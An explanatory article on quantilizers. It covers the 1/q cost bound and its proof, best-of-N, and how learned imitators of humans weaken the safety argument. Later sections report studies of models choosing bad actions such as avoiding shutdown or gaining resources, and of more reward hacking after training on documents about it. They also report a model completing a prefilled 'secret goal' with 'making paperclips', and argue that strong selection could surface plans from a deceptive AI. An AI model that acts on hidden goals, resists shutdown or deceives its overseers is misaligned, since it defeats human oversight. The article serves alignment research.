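# Quantilizer safety bounds when the base distribution is a learned imitation of humans

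## Quantilizers and the use of human behaviour as a base

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of its possible actions, rather than always taking the one with the highest score. The fraction is taken from a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible action. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Its appeal is the guarantee that an agent picking from the top tenth of its base does, on average, at most ten times the harm of an agent picking from the whole base, however badly the designers chose the score.

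The guarantee is therefore only as good as the base distribution. Taylor suggested using the actions that people would take. In practice, designers approximate those actions with a model trained to imitate people, and differences between the model and people can matter a good deal once the quantilizer starts selecting actions.

### The trouble with the highest score

Designers rarely manage to put everything they want into a score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects some well-known results of optimising an incomplete score. A program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept driving in a small circle, hitting the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

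Taylor connects such cases with Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) gives the example of a paperclip factory. Across ordinary factories, output correlates with usefulness to the owner, but a factory with an astronomically high output is probably doing something the owner would hate. A score can be accurate on average over ordinary actions and still be very wrong about one very rare action, because the rare action hardly affects the average. An agent that searches for the highest score will choose that action if the error greatly overrates it.

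An agent told to settle for "good enough" can still choose an extreme plan, because the threshold only rules out plans that score too low. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives the example of an agent that must paint one car pink and may accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The agent could still choose a plan that uses enormous resources to raise that chance to 99.999999%, or one that builds a second agent that maximises.

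An extreme plan that almost nobody would try has a tiny probability in the base distribution, and a quantilizer can increase that probability by at most a fixed factor. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even though the picker has not inspected any of the apples.

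### The procedure on ten actions

Suppose a company asks an AI system to free up space on its file server. The *proxy score*, U, is the number of gigabytes freed. The *cost*, c, is the harm an action causes that U doesn't measure. It is zero for a harmless action and never negative. Deleting the company's only backup would score very well on U.

The table lists ten actions from the highest score to the lowest. We assume for now that the base probabilities match how often the company's administrators would actually choose each action. The *quantile*, q, is the fraction of the base that the agent keeps, counted from the top score down, and here it is 0.2. The last column gives the *selected distribution*, S, which is how often the quantilizer takes each action.

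| Action | Score U (GB freed) | Base probability | Selected probability S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only backup | 900 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Compress the archive of old projects | 400 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Move old recordings to cheaper storage | 350 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Remove duplicate files | 200 | 0.12 | 0.249995 |
| Delete logs more than a year old | 120 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Uninstall unused programs | 60 | 0.10 | 0 |
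| Clear temporary files | 40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Empty the recycle bin | 25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Ask colleagues to tidy their folders | 10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.039999 | 0 |

The agent works down the list, adding up base probability until it reaches 0.2. The first three actions total just over 0.15. Removing duplicate files has a probability of 0.12, but the agent counts only the amount needed to reach 0.2, a little under 0.05. It excludes all actions further down the list. The agent then divides the remaining probabilities by 0.2, so that they again add up to one, and draws an action at random from the resulting distribution.

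Given the same table, a maximiser always deletes the backup, while the quantilizer deletes it five times in a million. This is five times as often as the administrators would, the largest increase possible for any action, since 1/q = 1/0.2 = 5. A short proof from this limit shows that the expected cost under S is at most the expected cost under the base, divided by q. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), the post that announced Taylor's work, gives the factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01.

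The designer can adjust q. At q = 1 the agent behaves like the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser over all the actions to which the base gives any probability. Demski and Garrabrant dislike this adjustability because lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

Real tasks have too many possible actions to list, especially when an "action" is a whole written plan or a long program, so the agent draws samples instead. With q = 0.01, it might draw 1,000 candidates from the base, rank them, and choose one of the top ten at random. A simpler related method, *best-of-N*, draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so N = 100 roughly corresponds to q = 0.01. Language model developers use best-of-N widely, usually with scores from a reward model. They train this model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one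 not, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments with best-of-N selection in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high, as one would expect from Goodhart's law. Choosing randomly with weights based on score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring candidate, helped only modestly.

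### Why human actions

Taylor came to the idea through a thought experiment in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post from 2015 or earlier. A machine assembles food atom by atom and must produce burritos like the ones it has seen. It learns a "natural" distribution from the examples, and its designers limit how much more probable any particular burrito can be than under that distribution. This limits cost in the same way as for a quantilizer. The list of posts in LessWrong's *Quantilization* shows that by September 2015 Taylor had combined this limit with a score to maximise. *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* then appeared in the proceedings of an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society, held in Phoenix, Arizona, in February 2016.

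MIRI's announcement suggested using a base of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The resulting agent would be a compromise between a person and a maximiser. The score would pull it towards effective actions that a typical person might miss, while the base would keep it near familiar ones. In one example, a system has the task of curing cancer. Giving people some other fatal disease would lower the cancer rate, so a crude score might rate that plan highly, but a human-weighted base would give it very little probability because a person is very unlikely to do something so bizarre.

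In Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019), the people who write the score also demonstrate the task. They may well leave some failures out of the score, but they should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. If so, people seldom cause the harms missing from the score, and the average loss from those harms under human behaviour is low. Carey explicitly assumes an upper bound on the average hidden loss in the demonstrations, and notes that without some such assumption no strategy can guarantee good results.

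The assumption is fairly plausible for the file server. Administrators free up disk space every day and companies survive it, so the company already bears whatever risk the administrators pose. The assumption is less plausible for tasks that no human has attempted. MIRI warned in its announcement that much depends on how designers specify the base.

The *human distribution* H gives the frequency with which the real people in question would take each action in the given situation. H(a) is the probability of action a.

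### From people to a model of people

No one has an explicit description of H. A designer can record what administrators did on particular occasions, but the agent will face situations that are not in the records, and it needs many candidate actions for each one. At q = 0.01, a single decision takes a hundred draws or more, and asking administrators for that many would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

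The obvious substitute is a model that has learned from human behaviour. An early Alignment Forum post, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, credits a colleague named Patrick with the suggestion to use a trained estimate of the actions a human would take as the base. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, gives the version that fits present systems, which is to train a language model on text that people wrote, prompt it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and treat its continuations as candidate actions. The mechanical part of building a quantilizer is now easier than LessWrong's reference page suggests; the page still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* proposes taking a language model or human imitator that one believes to be safe, estimating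 the score at the chosen percentile by sampling, and rejecting every candidate below it. The safety of this procedure depends mostly on whether that belief is correct.

The *imitator*, M, is a model that has learned from human behaviour to approximate H. It replaces H as the base distribution, and M(a) is the probability that it produces action a.

The simplest way to train an imitator is *behavioural cloning*. The designers collect examples that pair a situation with the action a person took in it. A neural network receives the situation and returns a probability for every available action. Training slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the recorded action more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

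The usual measure is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action. If an administrator cleared the temporary files and the model had given that action a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6 (in natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at one in a million it is 13.8. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so it heavily penalises a model for treating something a person did as impossible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the average loss is lowest when M equals H exactly. The average loss exceeds that minimum by the KL divergence from H to M, a directed measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

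Language models learn in the same way, by *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the human author wrote. To produce a plan, the model draws one token after another, and the probability of the plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

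*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) proves that behavioural cloning can come close to the step-by-step behaviour of almost any expert, given a powerful enough model and a low-level controller that keeps the system stable near the demonstrations. But the imitation can still give an action too little or too much probability. The post on Rényi divergence describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, though not by the method a human uses. Its imitation of a human solver rarely fills in the grid correctly, so a quantilizer built on that imitation rarely does either unless q is very small. In this example the imitation gives too little probability to something people do, but the worrying error for safety is giving too much probability to something people almost never do.

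### One harmful action

A simplified version of the file-server case isolates that error. Action A, deleting the only backup, has a cost of 1, and every other action has a cost of 0, so an agent's expected cost is the probability that it takes A. Administrators would take A with probability H(A) = 10<sup>-6</sup>, while the imitator takes it with probability M(A) = 10<sup>-4</sup>. The list has many thousands of actions instead of the table's ten, A is still ranked highest, and the agent uses q = 0.01.

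The imitator gives A a probability of 100 in a million, when the correct figure is 1 in a million. The error misplaces only 99 millionths of the imitator's total probability, so someone reading a few hundred of its suggestions would most likely never see it, but it makes A 100 times as likely as it should be.

Dividing the base rate of deleting the backup by q = 0.01 gives the quantilizer's rate. If the quantilizer could draw from the administrators themselves, it would delete the backup once in ten thousand decisions (10<sup>-6</sup>/0.01 = 10<sup>-4</sup>). Drawing from the imitator, it deletes the backup once in a hundred (10<sup>-4</sup>/0.01 = 10<sup>-2</sup>). The argument for trusting the base was about people, who delete the backup once in a million decisions, but the candidates come from the model, which does so once in ten thousand.

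## The cost bound and the premises it needs

The bound on a quantilizer's expected cost follows from how the procedure assigns probability to actions. It holds for any base distribution, human or not, so here B(a) is the probability of action a under the agent's base distribution. S(a) is again the probability of a after selection.

### From a limit on probability to a limit on cost

An action that ranks wholly above the cutoff has S(a) = B(a)/q, and one wholly below it has S(a) = 0. At most one action straddles the cutoff, as removing duplicate files did in the file-server table. If the actions ranked above it have a total base probability of P, only q − P of its own probability counts, so S(a) = (q − P)/q. The running total reaches q within this action, which means that q − P is at most B(a). Every action therefore satisfies

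S(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

The *density ratio* of an action is its probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another. The inequality keeps the ratio S(a)/B(a) at or below 1/q. Expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of probability times cost, so

E<sub>S</sub>[c] = Σ S(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q)c(a) = E<sub>B</sub>[c]/q.

The middle step multiplies both sides of the first inequality by c(a), which is valid only because costs are never negative. The proof doesn't use the score U, so the bound holds even if U is completely wrong or an adversary designed it to favour harmful actions.

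No factor smaller than 1/q would work for every possible cost. When all the harmful actions rank above the cutoff, each has S(a) = B(a)/q, and the two sides of the cost inequality are equal. This happens in the file server example, where the only harmful action in the table, deleting the backup, has the top score. The cost is below the bound if all the harmful actions rank below the cutoff, which makes the quantilizer's cost zero, or if every action does the same harm, which makes its cost equal to the base distribution's.

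The limit can also be true but useless. Suppose no action has a cost above 1 and the base distribution's average cost is 0.02. At q = 0.01, the limit on the quantilizer's average cost is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which any agent would satisfy.

### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way, as MIRI mentioned in its announcement. The proof assumes that all the designer knows about the hidden cost is that its average under the base distribution is at most some number k.

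For any agent, let a be the action with the highest density ratio, and let t be that ratio. The designer doesn't know which actions carry the hidden cost, so all of it could fall on a. If a has cost k/B(a) and every other action has cost zero, the base's average cost is exactly k. The agent takes that action t times as often as the base does, so its average cost is tk. The earlier derivation, with t in place of 1/q, shows that the average can't be higher. For a given k, an agent's worst-case average cost therefore depends only on its largest density ratio.

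This counts heavily against agents that settle on one action. Compressing the archive of old projects has a base probability of 0.05, so an agent that always does it has a ratio of 20 and a worst case of 20k. This worst case applies even if compression looks harmless, because the designer in this setting doesn't know which actions do the harm. Carey points out that many ways of combining imitation with optimisation have the same weakness, because they add the two objectives and choose the single action with the best total. When actions vary continuously and each exact action has a base probability of zero, the possible loss from such a choice has no limit.

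A designer who will accept a worst case of 5k must keep every ratio at or below 5. To get the highest average score under that cap, the designer gives the top-ranked action five times its base probability, then does the same for the next, until the probabilities add up to one. This is the quantilizer with q = 0.2. On the file server it frees about 325 GB per decision on average, compared with 119 GB for the base.

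The quantilizer's optimality depends on the designer not knowing which actions are safe. A designer who has checked that compressing the archive is safe can do it every time, freeing 400 GB with no hidden risk.

### The same limit for best-of-N

For best-of-N, the factor is N instead of 1/q. The agent can output action a only if at least one of its N draws was a, and the chance of that is at most N × B(a).

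*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) derives the exact probability for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores lower than a. The agent outputs a when all N draws score no higher than a, but not all of them score lower, which has probability

(F + B(a))<sup>N</sup> − F<sup>N</sup>.

If an action a is top-ranked and very rare, best-of-N selects it with probability almost exactly N × B(a). A harmful action of this kind is therefore nearly N times as likely under best-of-N as under the base distribution.

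A similar counting argument applies to a quantilizer that draws n candidates from the base distribution and picks one of the top m at random. On average, the draws contain n × B(a) copies of action a. At worst, all of these land in the top m, where each has a 1/m chance of being picked, so the probability of picking a is S(a) ≤ (n/m)B(a). With 1,000 draws and a pick from the top ten, the factor is 100, the same as for an exact quantilizer with q = 0.01. Sampling doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as every candidate really comes from the base distribution.

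Best-of-N can gain less than a quantilizer with the same worst-case factor. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) represents the outputs as segments of a line from 0 to 1, arranged in order of score, each with a length equal to its base probability. Best-of-N draws n random points on this line and keeps the highest. With 100 points, the highest still falls outside the top 1% of the line about 37% of the time. In the file server example, best-of-5 has the same worst-case factor as the quantilizer with q = 0.2, but it frees about 275 GB on average, compared with the quantilizer's 325 GB. Taylor's optimality result implies that best-of-5 could never free more on average than this quantilizer.

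### When the score also leaves out benefits

So far the score has left out only harms, but real scores leave out benefits too. Carey writes an action's true performance as U + I, where U is the explicit reward the designer wrote down and I is the implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left unstated and can be positive or negative. Human demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their average implicit reward is at least −k, so people lose at most k on average through things the score omits.

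Carey's Theorem 5, which slightly extends a result of Taylor's, assumes that the implicit reward of an action never exceeds some ceiling b. A quantilizer that draws from the demonstrations then has an average true performance of at least

E<sub>S</sub>[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

With b = 0, the implicit reward is never positive, and the theorem reduces to the cost bound with c = −I. A designer could also use the formula to choose q. Suppose the administrators' hidden losses average the equivalent of 10 GB per decision, so k = 10. The guarantees for the file server are then as follows.

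| Quantile q | Average score (GB) | Largest possible average hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 10 | 109 |
| 0.2 | 325 | 50 | 275 |
| 0.15 | 367 | 67 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 1,000 | −600 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.15. Lowering q further can raise the score only slightly, while the possible loss keeps growing in proportion to 1/q.

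A positive ceiling b weakens the guarantee. The shortfall b − I is never negative, so it can be treated as a cost, and its average over the demonstrations is at most b + k. Dividing this bound by q gives the theorem. With b = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the guarantee at q = 0.2 drops from 275 to −125.

The reason is that people's unscored gains may have offset their unscored losses. Suppose that compressing the archive makes old contracts unreadable, an unscored loss of 3,600, while deleting old logs removes personal data that the company had a duty to erase, an unscored gain of 1,000. Administrators compress 5% of the time and delete logs 18% of the time, so the loss and the gain both average 180 and cancel out. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 compresses 25% of the time and never deletes logs, so its unscored loss averages 900.

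If the gains are unbounded, Carey proves that only exact imitation, q = 1, keeps any guarantee. Any agent that differs from the demonstrators must take some action more often than they do and another less often. An arbitrarily large harm on the first action and a compensating benefit on the second would leave the demonstrators no worse off but make the agent's outcome arbitrarily bad. In the reverse case, where hidden losses are bounded but hidden gains are not, Carey finds that the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating, never from a quantilizer in between.

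MIRI reported Taylor's related finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The cost bound still holds in all of these examples, but applying it requires evidence of the harm people do before any benefits are subtracted. If we count only harms in the contracts example, the administrators' average cost is 180, and the quantilizer's 900 is exactly five times that. A company that looked at its overall results would have seen its administrators breaking even and might have put their cost at zero.

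### Selecting once or at every step

An agent that looks after a server for a month makes thousands of choices, and its guarantee depends on what the designer treats as a single action.

One option is to treat the whole month as one action. The base then assigns probabilities to complete plans, the agent selects once, and expected cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q. Each plan can be a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise, so the agent can still react to events. Carey defines actions this way for tasks with many steps.

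Alternatively, the agent can run a fresh selection at each step. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step contributes a factor of up to 1/q, so over T steps the ratio can reach (1/q)<sup>T</sup>. At q = 0.1, the ratio can reach ten billion after ten steps.

That figure is a worst case, but an ordinary example can reach it. Suppose a company keeps a copy of its backup on each of three servers, and the agent clears space on one server after another. Losing one or two copies does no harm. An administrator deletes each copy with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, so the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. Deleting the copy always has the top score. With q = 0.01 at each step, the agent deletes each copy with probability 1 in 10 and loses all three with probability 1 in 1,000, which is a million times the human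 rate. If the agent instead made a single selection over complete three-server plans, it would lose all three at most once in ten million runs.

The bound is much tighter if the harms of separate steps add up and no step affects later situations. Each step's expected cost then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. This bound does not cover harm that depends on a combination of steps, each harmless alone. MIRI's announcement lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the problems Taylor left open.

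Selecting whole plans is safer, but it gives up most of the benefit of selection. In a task of 100 independent steps whose scores roughly follow a bell curve, choosing from the top 1% at each step raises the average score by about 2.7 standard deviations per step. Choosing from the top 1% of complete plans raises it by only about 0.27, because good and bad luck largely average out within each plan. A developer of language model agents faces the same choice. Applying best-of-N to finished pieces of work involves one selection, but applying it at each of a hundred tool calls involves a hundred, with a worst-case factor of N<sup>100</sup>.

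The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed an intermediate approach for environments with a finite number of states. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for the states visited, with later penalties counting for less. The largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state and how often the trusted policy does then replaces 1/q. Kosoy gives an algorithm that finds the best trade-off between score and worst-case cost in polynomial time, though the solution is no longer to sample from a top fraction. The additive assumption can cover the three backups only if the description of a state includes how many copies remain.

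### The safety argument in three premises

The case for trusting a quantilizer with a human base comes down to three premises:

1. The agent selects no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution produces it.
2. People rarely cause great harm, so the expected cost under the human distribution, E<sub>H</sub>[c], is small.
3. The base distribution is the human distribution.

Together they give E<sub>S</sub>[c] ≤ E<sub>H</sub>[c]/q, which is small if people's expected cost is small enough compared with q.

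The limit on the density ratio is a theorem that depends only on how the agent draws, ranks and picks actions, which a programmer can check in the code. If the agent selects at every step, the designer has to replace 1/q with the larger factor, but no observation of the world could refute the limit.

The claim that people rarely cause great harm is empirical, and it is more secure for some tasks than for others. It must also be stronger when the agent selects more aggressively, that is, when q is smaller. The bound keeps the quantilizer's expected cost below a given level only if people's own expected cost is below q times that level. At q = 0.01, an agent that should delete the backup at most once in a million decisions must be based on administrators who would delete it at most once in a hundred million. A company may well have such administrators, but it would struggle to show this from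 its records.

When the agent draws its candidates from an imitator, the base is the imitator's distribution M rather than the human distribution H. *Embedded Agency* raised the general question of where trusted distributions come from. Carey acknowledged a version of this problem when testing quantilizers, noting that the agents learned from a sample of human play rather than from the distribution behind it, and that this could compromise the theoretical guarantee. M and H may be close, but the argument needs either that they be equal or a further premise about how they differ.

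With M as the base, the proof goes through line by line and gives

E<sub>S</sub>[c] ≤ E<sub>M</sub>[c]/q.

This is a perfectly valid limit on the quantilizer's cost, in terms of the imitator's cost. To see what has happened to the human figure, split the imitator's expected cost into two parts:

E<sub>M</sub>[c] = E<sub>H</sub>[c] + Σ (M(a) − H(a))c(a).

The premise about people covers only E<sub>H</sub>[c]. The sum after it is the extra cost due to imitation error, and dividing by q enlarges both terms by the same factor. In the earlier example with one harmful action, people's behaviour accounts for only one hundredth of the bound, and imitation error accounts for the rest. If the imitator had been less likely than people to delete the backup, the error term would have been negative and the human bound would have held with a margin.

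The error term can be large even when M and H differ only slightly, because each difference is multiplied by a cost. An excess probability of one in a million adds very little if the action wastes an hour of someone's time, but a great deal if it destroys the company. If the imitator produces an action that people never take, even a perfect human safety record doesn't limit the loss, as Carey's treatment of such actions implies.

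*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) draws the same distinction for a related method, KL regularisation, in which training penalises an agent for moving away from a base policy. The paper describes a learned imitator as a "mere approximation" of the trusted policy that designers would ideally use. When the base is a Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about the person, the paper sums up the agent's rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The bracketed words matter because administrators may be certain that they would never delete the only backup, but the imitator learns only from their past actions, which may include no occasion when deleting it was an option.

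## Whose behaviour a trained imitator reproduces

An imitator can match its training data exactly and still be a poor substitute for the administrators. The safety argument relies on how rarely certain trusted people do harm, but the data usually comes from a much larger crowd. A "human" base could mean any of four distributions:

1. The actions that trusted people take when they do this particular task. This is the human distribution H.
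2. The actions of everyone who contributed to the data, including beginners, saboteurs and people having a bad day.
3. The text that these contributors left behind.
4. The text that a model produces after a prompt such as "a good person attempts this task".

Text is an incomplete record of what people do. An administrator who clears the temporary files has no reason to tell anyone, while one who deletes the only backup may publish a long account of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) compares training data to a camera's pictures. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, from what people choose to publish to what developers collect and filter. A language model learns to predict the text this process produces.

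Prompting widens the gap between the people we want the model to imitate and the people it does imitate, because a prompt only conditions the model on certain words, and careless administrators also write "I am a careful administrator". Jermyn concedes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a prompt meant to produce a good person may instead produce someone who wrongly believes they are good, since such a person fits the prompt equally well.

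### A perfect fit to mixed data

Suppose a model has learned, without any statistical error, how often each plan follows a request to free up disk space. Source i wrote a share w<sub>i</sub> of the relevant text and chooses action A, deleting the only backup, with probability r<sub>i</sub>. The model's probability for A is then

M(A) = Σ w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>.

The table uses invented figures in which trusted administrators wrote almost everything.

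| Source | Share of relevant text | Rate of deleting the only backup | Contribution to M(A), per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted administrators | 98.89% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Saboteurs | 0.01% | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| Fiction with a villain | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Machine-written text | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 30 |

The total is 101 per million, almost the same as for the imitator in the introduction, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 again deletes the backup about once in a hundred decisions. Further training on the same mixture wouldn't help, because lowering M(A) to the administrators' rate would raise the log loss.

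The other sources together can add only about one in a million to M(A) if it is to stay below twice the administrators' rate. If the backup is deleted in a tenth of their texts, they can supply at most one text in 100,000.

Real training data is much less pure than that. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, a large training mixture, and found that documents classed as harmful contained 5.5% of the tokens. Few of those documents can be about file servers, so the figure shouldn't be used directly in the formula, but it suggests how hard a limit of one in 100,000 would be to meet.

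Machine-written text has also become common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. A developer can't reliably exclude such text from training data by trusting familiar authors. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) describes websites that appear to have switched from human to machine writing, including one that kept the same author name.

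Machine-written text harms the base distribution only if the behaviour in it is worse than people's. If 24% of the training text were machine-written, a deletion rate of about 4 in 10,000 in that text would be enough to raise M(A) to 100 per million. The share in a particular training set could be much lower, because the 24% includes pages that people wrote and a model edited, and because developers filter web pages before training on them. Training only on older text would avoid most of the problem, but Hubinger and colleagues note that this gives up a lot of useful data.

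### Stories about AI

The shares in the formula are conditional on the prompt. A source that makes up a tiny part of the whole collection can have the largest share when the prompt resembles it, and prompts for agents often include a statement that the agent is an AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much the text about AI in a model's training data affects its behaviour. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then prompted each model as an AI assistant and gave it a choice of two actions, one of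 them bad, in each of several thousand scenarios. The bad action typically served a goal such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios matching the synthetic documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

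If the prompt left every source's share unchanged, an extra 1% of documents could move these rates by at most about one percentage point. The stories of well-behaved AIs moved them by more than 30 points, presumably because a prompt about an AI assistant makes those documents much more relevant than the rest of the collection. A developer who wants to know how contaminated a base is therefore has to look at the text that resembles the agent's situation, because an average over the whole collection could be very misleading.

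The test was limited because the models were small, they chose between two written options instead of acting, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which documents stating that language models exploit flaws in their rewards made models do so more often, and documents stating the opposite made them do so less.

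Finished products can also behave like fictional villains. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started the reasoning of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories of AI takeover. The researchers think it very unlikely that the model's later training encouraged that particular goal.

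### Asking for an unusually able person

An ordinary person's plan is often not good enough, so a designer may ask for a better one. Jermyn considers changing the prompt to "a good and extremely capable person". This could produce the best human performance in the data, but very able people can also do more damage. Jermyn gives the example of a biologist who invents something extremely useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier. We can't infer from the safety record of ordinary biologists that imitating such a person would be safe.

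Asking for exceptional quality can also change the kind of author a model imitates. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which almost certainly came from a leading human player in 1990 and almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Suppose machines wrote 1% of the plans for some task, and half of the machine plans but only one in a thousand human plans are of the requested quality. Machines then wrote about 83% of the plans of that quality, and a perfectly accurate model asked for such plans will reproduce that proportion.

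Drawing many candidates and keeping the best has a similar effect. Jermyn argues that as q falls, the selected text may come from the same biologist on the best day of their life, then from a biologist more able than anyone alive, and eventually from a deceptive AI posing as a good and brilliant human biologist. The training data need not contain any such AI. According to Hubinger and colleagues, it is enough that the model can represent one and assigns a higher probability to it than to a human author as the source of the requested text.

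It is uncertain how often current models do this. Hubinger and colleagues report that an older OpenAI model ended an essay about AI with the statement that an AI had written it. However, that model had received further training after learning to predict text, and the further training may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

Even a small chance that a candidate comes from a deceptive AI matters when an agent draws many candidates. If that chance is p for each independent draw, Hubinger and colleagues estimate that one will appear after roughly 1/p draws. With p = 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 draws per decision, about one decision in ten includes such a candidate. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer still selects such a candidate in at most 1% of decisions, but the rate could be close to that limit because a deceptive AI would write its plan to score well.

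The prompt has no comparable limit. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, treats prompting as a form of quantilization with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. For a prompt x, the reasoning is

M(a given x) = M(a and x)/M(x) ≤ M(a)/M(x).

If one text in a million contains the prompt, prompting can make an action up to a million times as likely as it is in the data overall. Selection at q = 0.01 can multiply this by another hundred, making the action up to a hundred million times as likely. A good safety record for writers in general therefore gives almost no protection after a specific prompt, and the designer needs evidence about the people who write texts containing that prompt.

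Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to a generative model. A hundred draws provide less than seven bits of selection, since 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, and the same computing power might be better used on a larger model. One commenter replied that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than agents not built on generative models, but only when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter thought the trade-off between selection and safety mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. The mixture calculation supports this, since its hundredfold increase in harm is present before any selection.

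Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee needs an upper limit on the hidden cost, and Jermyn doubted that a useful one exists. The proof needs a limit only on the average cost under the base distribution, but a designer who can't say how much harm the rarest authors would do can't supply that limit either.

A third commenter suggested raising performance gradually. The model would generate attempts, learn from them, and then aim for the top few percent of all results so far, so that the standard for a "pretty good biologist" slowly rose. Jermyn replied that a gradual path could still lead from an ordinary person to a dangerous AI. The density ratios also multiply across rounds. If each round trained only on the top 5% of the previous round's output, an action could become 20 times as likely each round and 8,000 times as likely after three.

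### Skills the imitator lacks

In the cases so far, the model has been able to do whatever the people it imitates did. The Sudoku imitator from the introduction is an exception. A person solves the puzzle by ruling out digits cell by cell, but the imitator can't carry out those steps and learns only roughly what completed grids look like.

Suppose people solve 95% of puzzles and the imitator solves one in 10,000. H and M then barely overlap, although the designer trained M on human solutions. A quantilizer that ranks correct grids first succeeds only 1% of the time at q = 0.01. To succeed every time, it needs q = 0.0001, which makes the cost bound a hundred times weaker than at q = 0.01.

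On the file server, a missing skill could be dangerous. Careful administrators delete an old backup only after restoring a file from the new one. An imitator that can't perform this test may still learn to write "new backup tested" followed by the command to delete the old one. Its text would look the same as a careful administrator's, but the deletion would be much riskier because the new backup might not work.

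### Models tuned after pretraining

Most language models in use are no longer plain imitators. After *pretraining*, the stage of learning to predict text, developers tune them on examples of good answers and then reinforce the answers that score well. Marks and colleagues explain that a pretrained model with a suitable prompt can already serve as a crude assistant while still only predicting text. Tuning changes the model itself, making it more likely to give the answers its developers prefer.

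The change in probabilities can be large. A common method is to reward good answers under KL regularisation, with a penalty of weight β. If M is the pretrained model, the best possible result is

M′(a) = M(a)e<sup>R(a)/β</sup>/Z,

where R(a) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 1 and almost every action has a reward of 0, a very rare action with a reward of 10 becomes about 22,000 times as likely. A quantilizer that uses M′ as its base then selects a second time, and its factor of 1/q comes on top of that increase.

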